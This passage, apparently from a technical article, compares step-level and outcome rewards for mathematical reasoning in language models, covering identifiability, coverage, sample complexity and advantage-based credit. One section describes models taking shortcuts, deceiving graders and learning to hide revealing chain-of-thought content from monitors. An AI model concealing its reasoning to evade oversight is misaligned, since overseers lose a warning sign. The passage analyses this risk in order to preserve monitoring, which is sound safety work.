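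The estimated step rewards don't necessarily locate errors either. If two steps always occur together, moving reward from one to the other leaves every total unchanged, so the data can't determine how to split the reward between them. This doesn't affect predictions of the totals, but it makes the estimates unsuitable as step labels.

Coverage is a further problem for written mathematics. In a game, many histories can lead to the same position, so the data can cover a student's positions even if it contains none of the student's games. For a language model, the position is normally the whole text so far. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge, in discussing a related training method, that C then essentially compares complete solutions. If a student is twice as likely as the data's author to choose each of 20 steps, the ratio for the whole solution is 2²⁰, or about a million. The guarantee is then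 too weak to help a developer choose between the two kinds of supervision.

The factors that the theorem sets aside may also matter in practice. The amount of data that guarantees a given accuracy grows with H³, which is 8,000 for 20 steps, although the real requirement may be much lower. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives an advantage for step labels of n/ln n for n steps and reports that 20-step solutions need about 6.7 times fewer examples. It describes this figure as measured, but 20/ln 20 is also 6.7, so it's unclear how much the measurement adds to the formula. The theorem allows a factor of this size, so the two papers don't contradict each other. The theorem also leaves out the amount of computation and the difficulty of training, which Jia, Rakhlin and Xie suggest may explain any gap that experiments find.

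Their second result is more directly useful for assigning credit. Suppose a reference model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after step 2 of the five-step solution, 10% after step 3, 5% after step 4 and never after step 5. Rewarding each step by the change in this success rate, called its advantage, gives −0.70 for the native error at step 3 and −0.05 for each inherited error. They prove that rewarding advantages leads to the same best student as the original reward, while rewarding the success rate can lead to a worse one. Advantages assign most of the penalty to the native error without any human step labels. But they still measure progress towards the answer, so a false step that raises the success rate will earn a reward.

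### Written solutions and private reasoning

Many current models first write a private chain of thought, where they try ideas, make guesses and abandon attempts, and then write a solution for the reader. A step judge can grade either text, but the case for grading the solution is much stronger.

Every step in a written solution should be valid, no matter how the writer found the argument. If a model guesses that the width of the rectangle is 5 cm and then shows that 5 and 13 satisfy both conditions, the guess isn't an error in the solution. In private reasoning, the same guess is useful, and so is a wrong attempt that the model later rejects. A judge that penalized every false line there would discourage the model from exploring.

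Private reasoning also helps people monitor models, because it may reveal that a model took a shortcut or tried to deceive its grader. If the grader rewards reasoning that looks good, the model can learn to leave out the revealing parts without changing its behaviour. The developer would then lose a warning sign. This is a reason to hide the private text from graders during reinforcement learning, and to let monitors read it without using their findings as rewards.

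Hiding the private text from graders doesn't guarantee that it is honest. Uesato and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect the computation inside a model, most of which takes place in its activations. Rewards for the answer or the written solution also affect the private text indirectly, because the same parameters produce it. A low step-wise error rate in the written solution is still useful, because a reader can check a valid argument without knowing how the model produced it.

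The distinction between working and solution is harder to apply to small models such as Qwen2.5-0.5B, which in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* wrote a single text that served as both. The distinction also matters for supervised fine-tuning, where the training data may include a teacher's private reasoning. A developer can filter the written solutions strictly and the reasoning more loosely, removing only the errors in the reasoning that the teacher left uncorrected.
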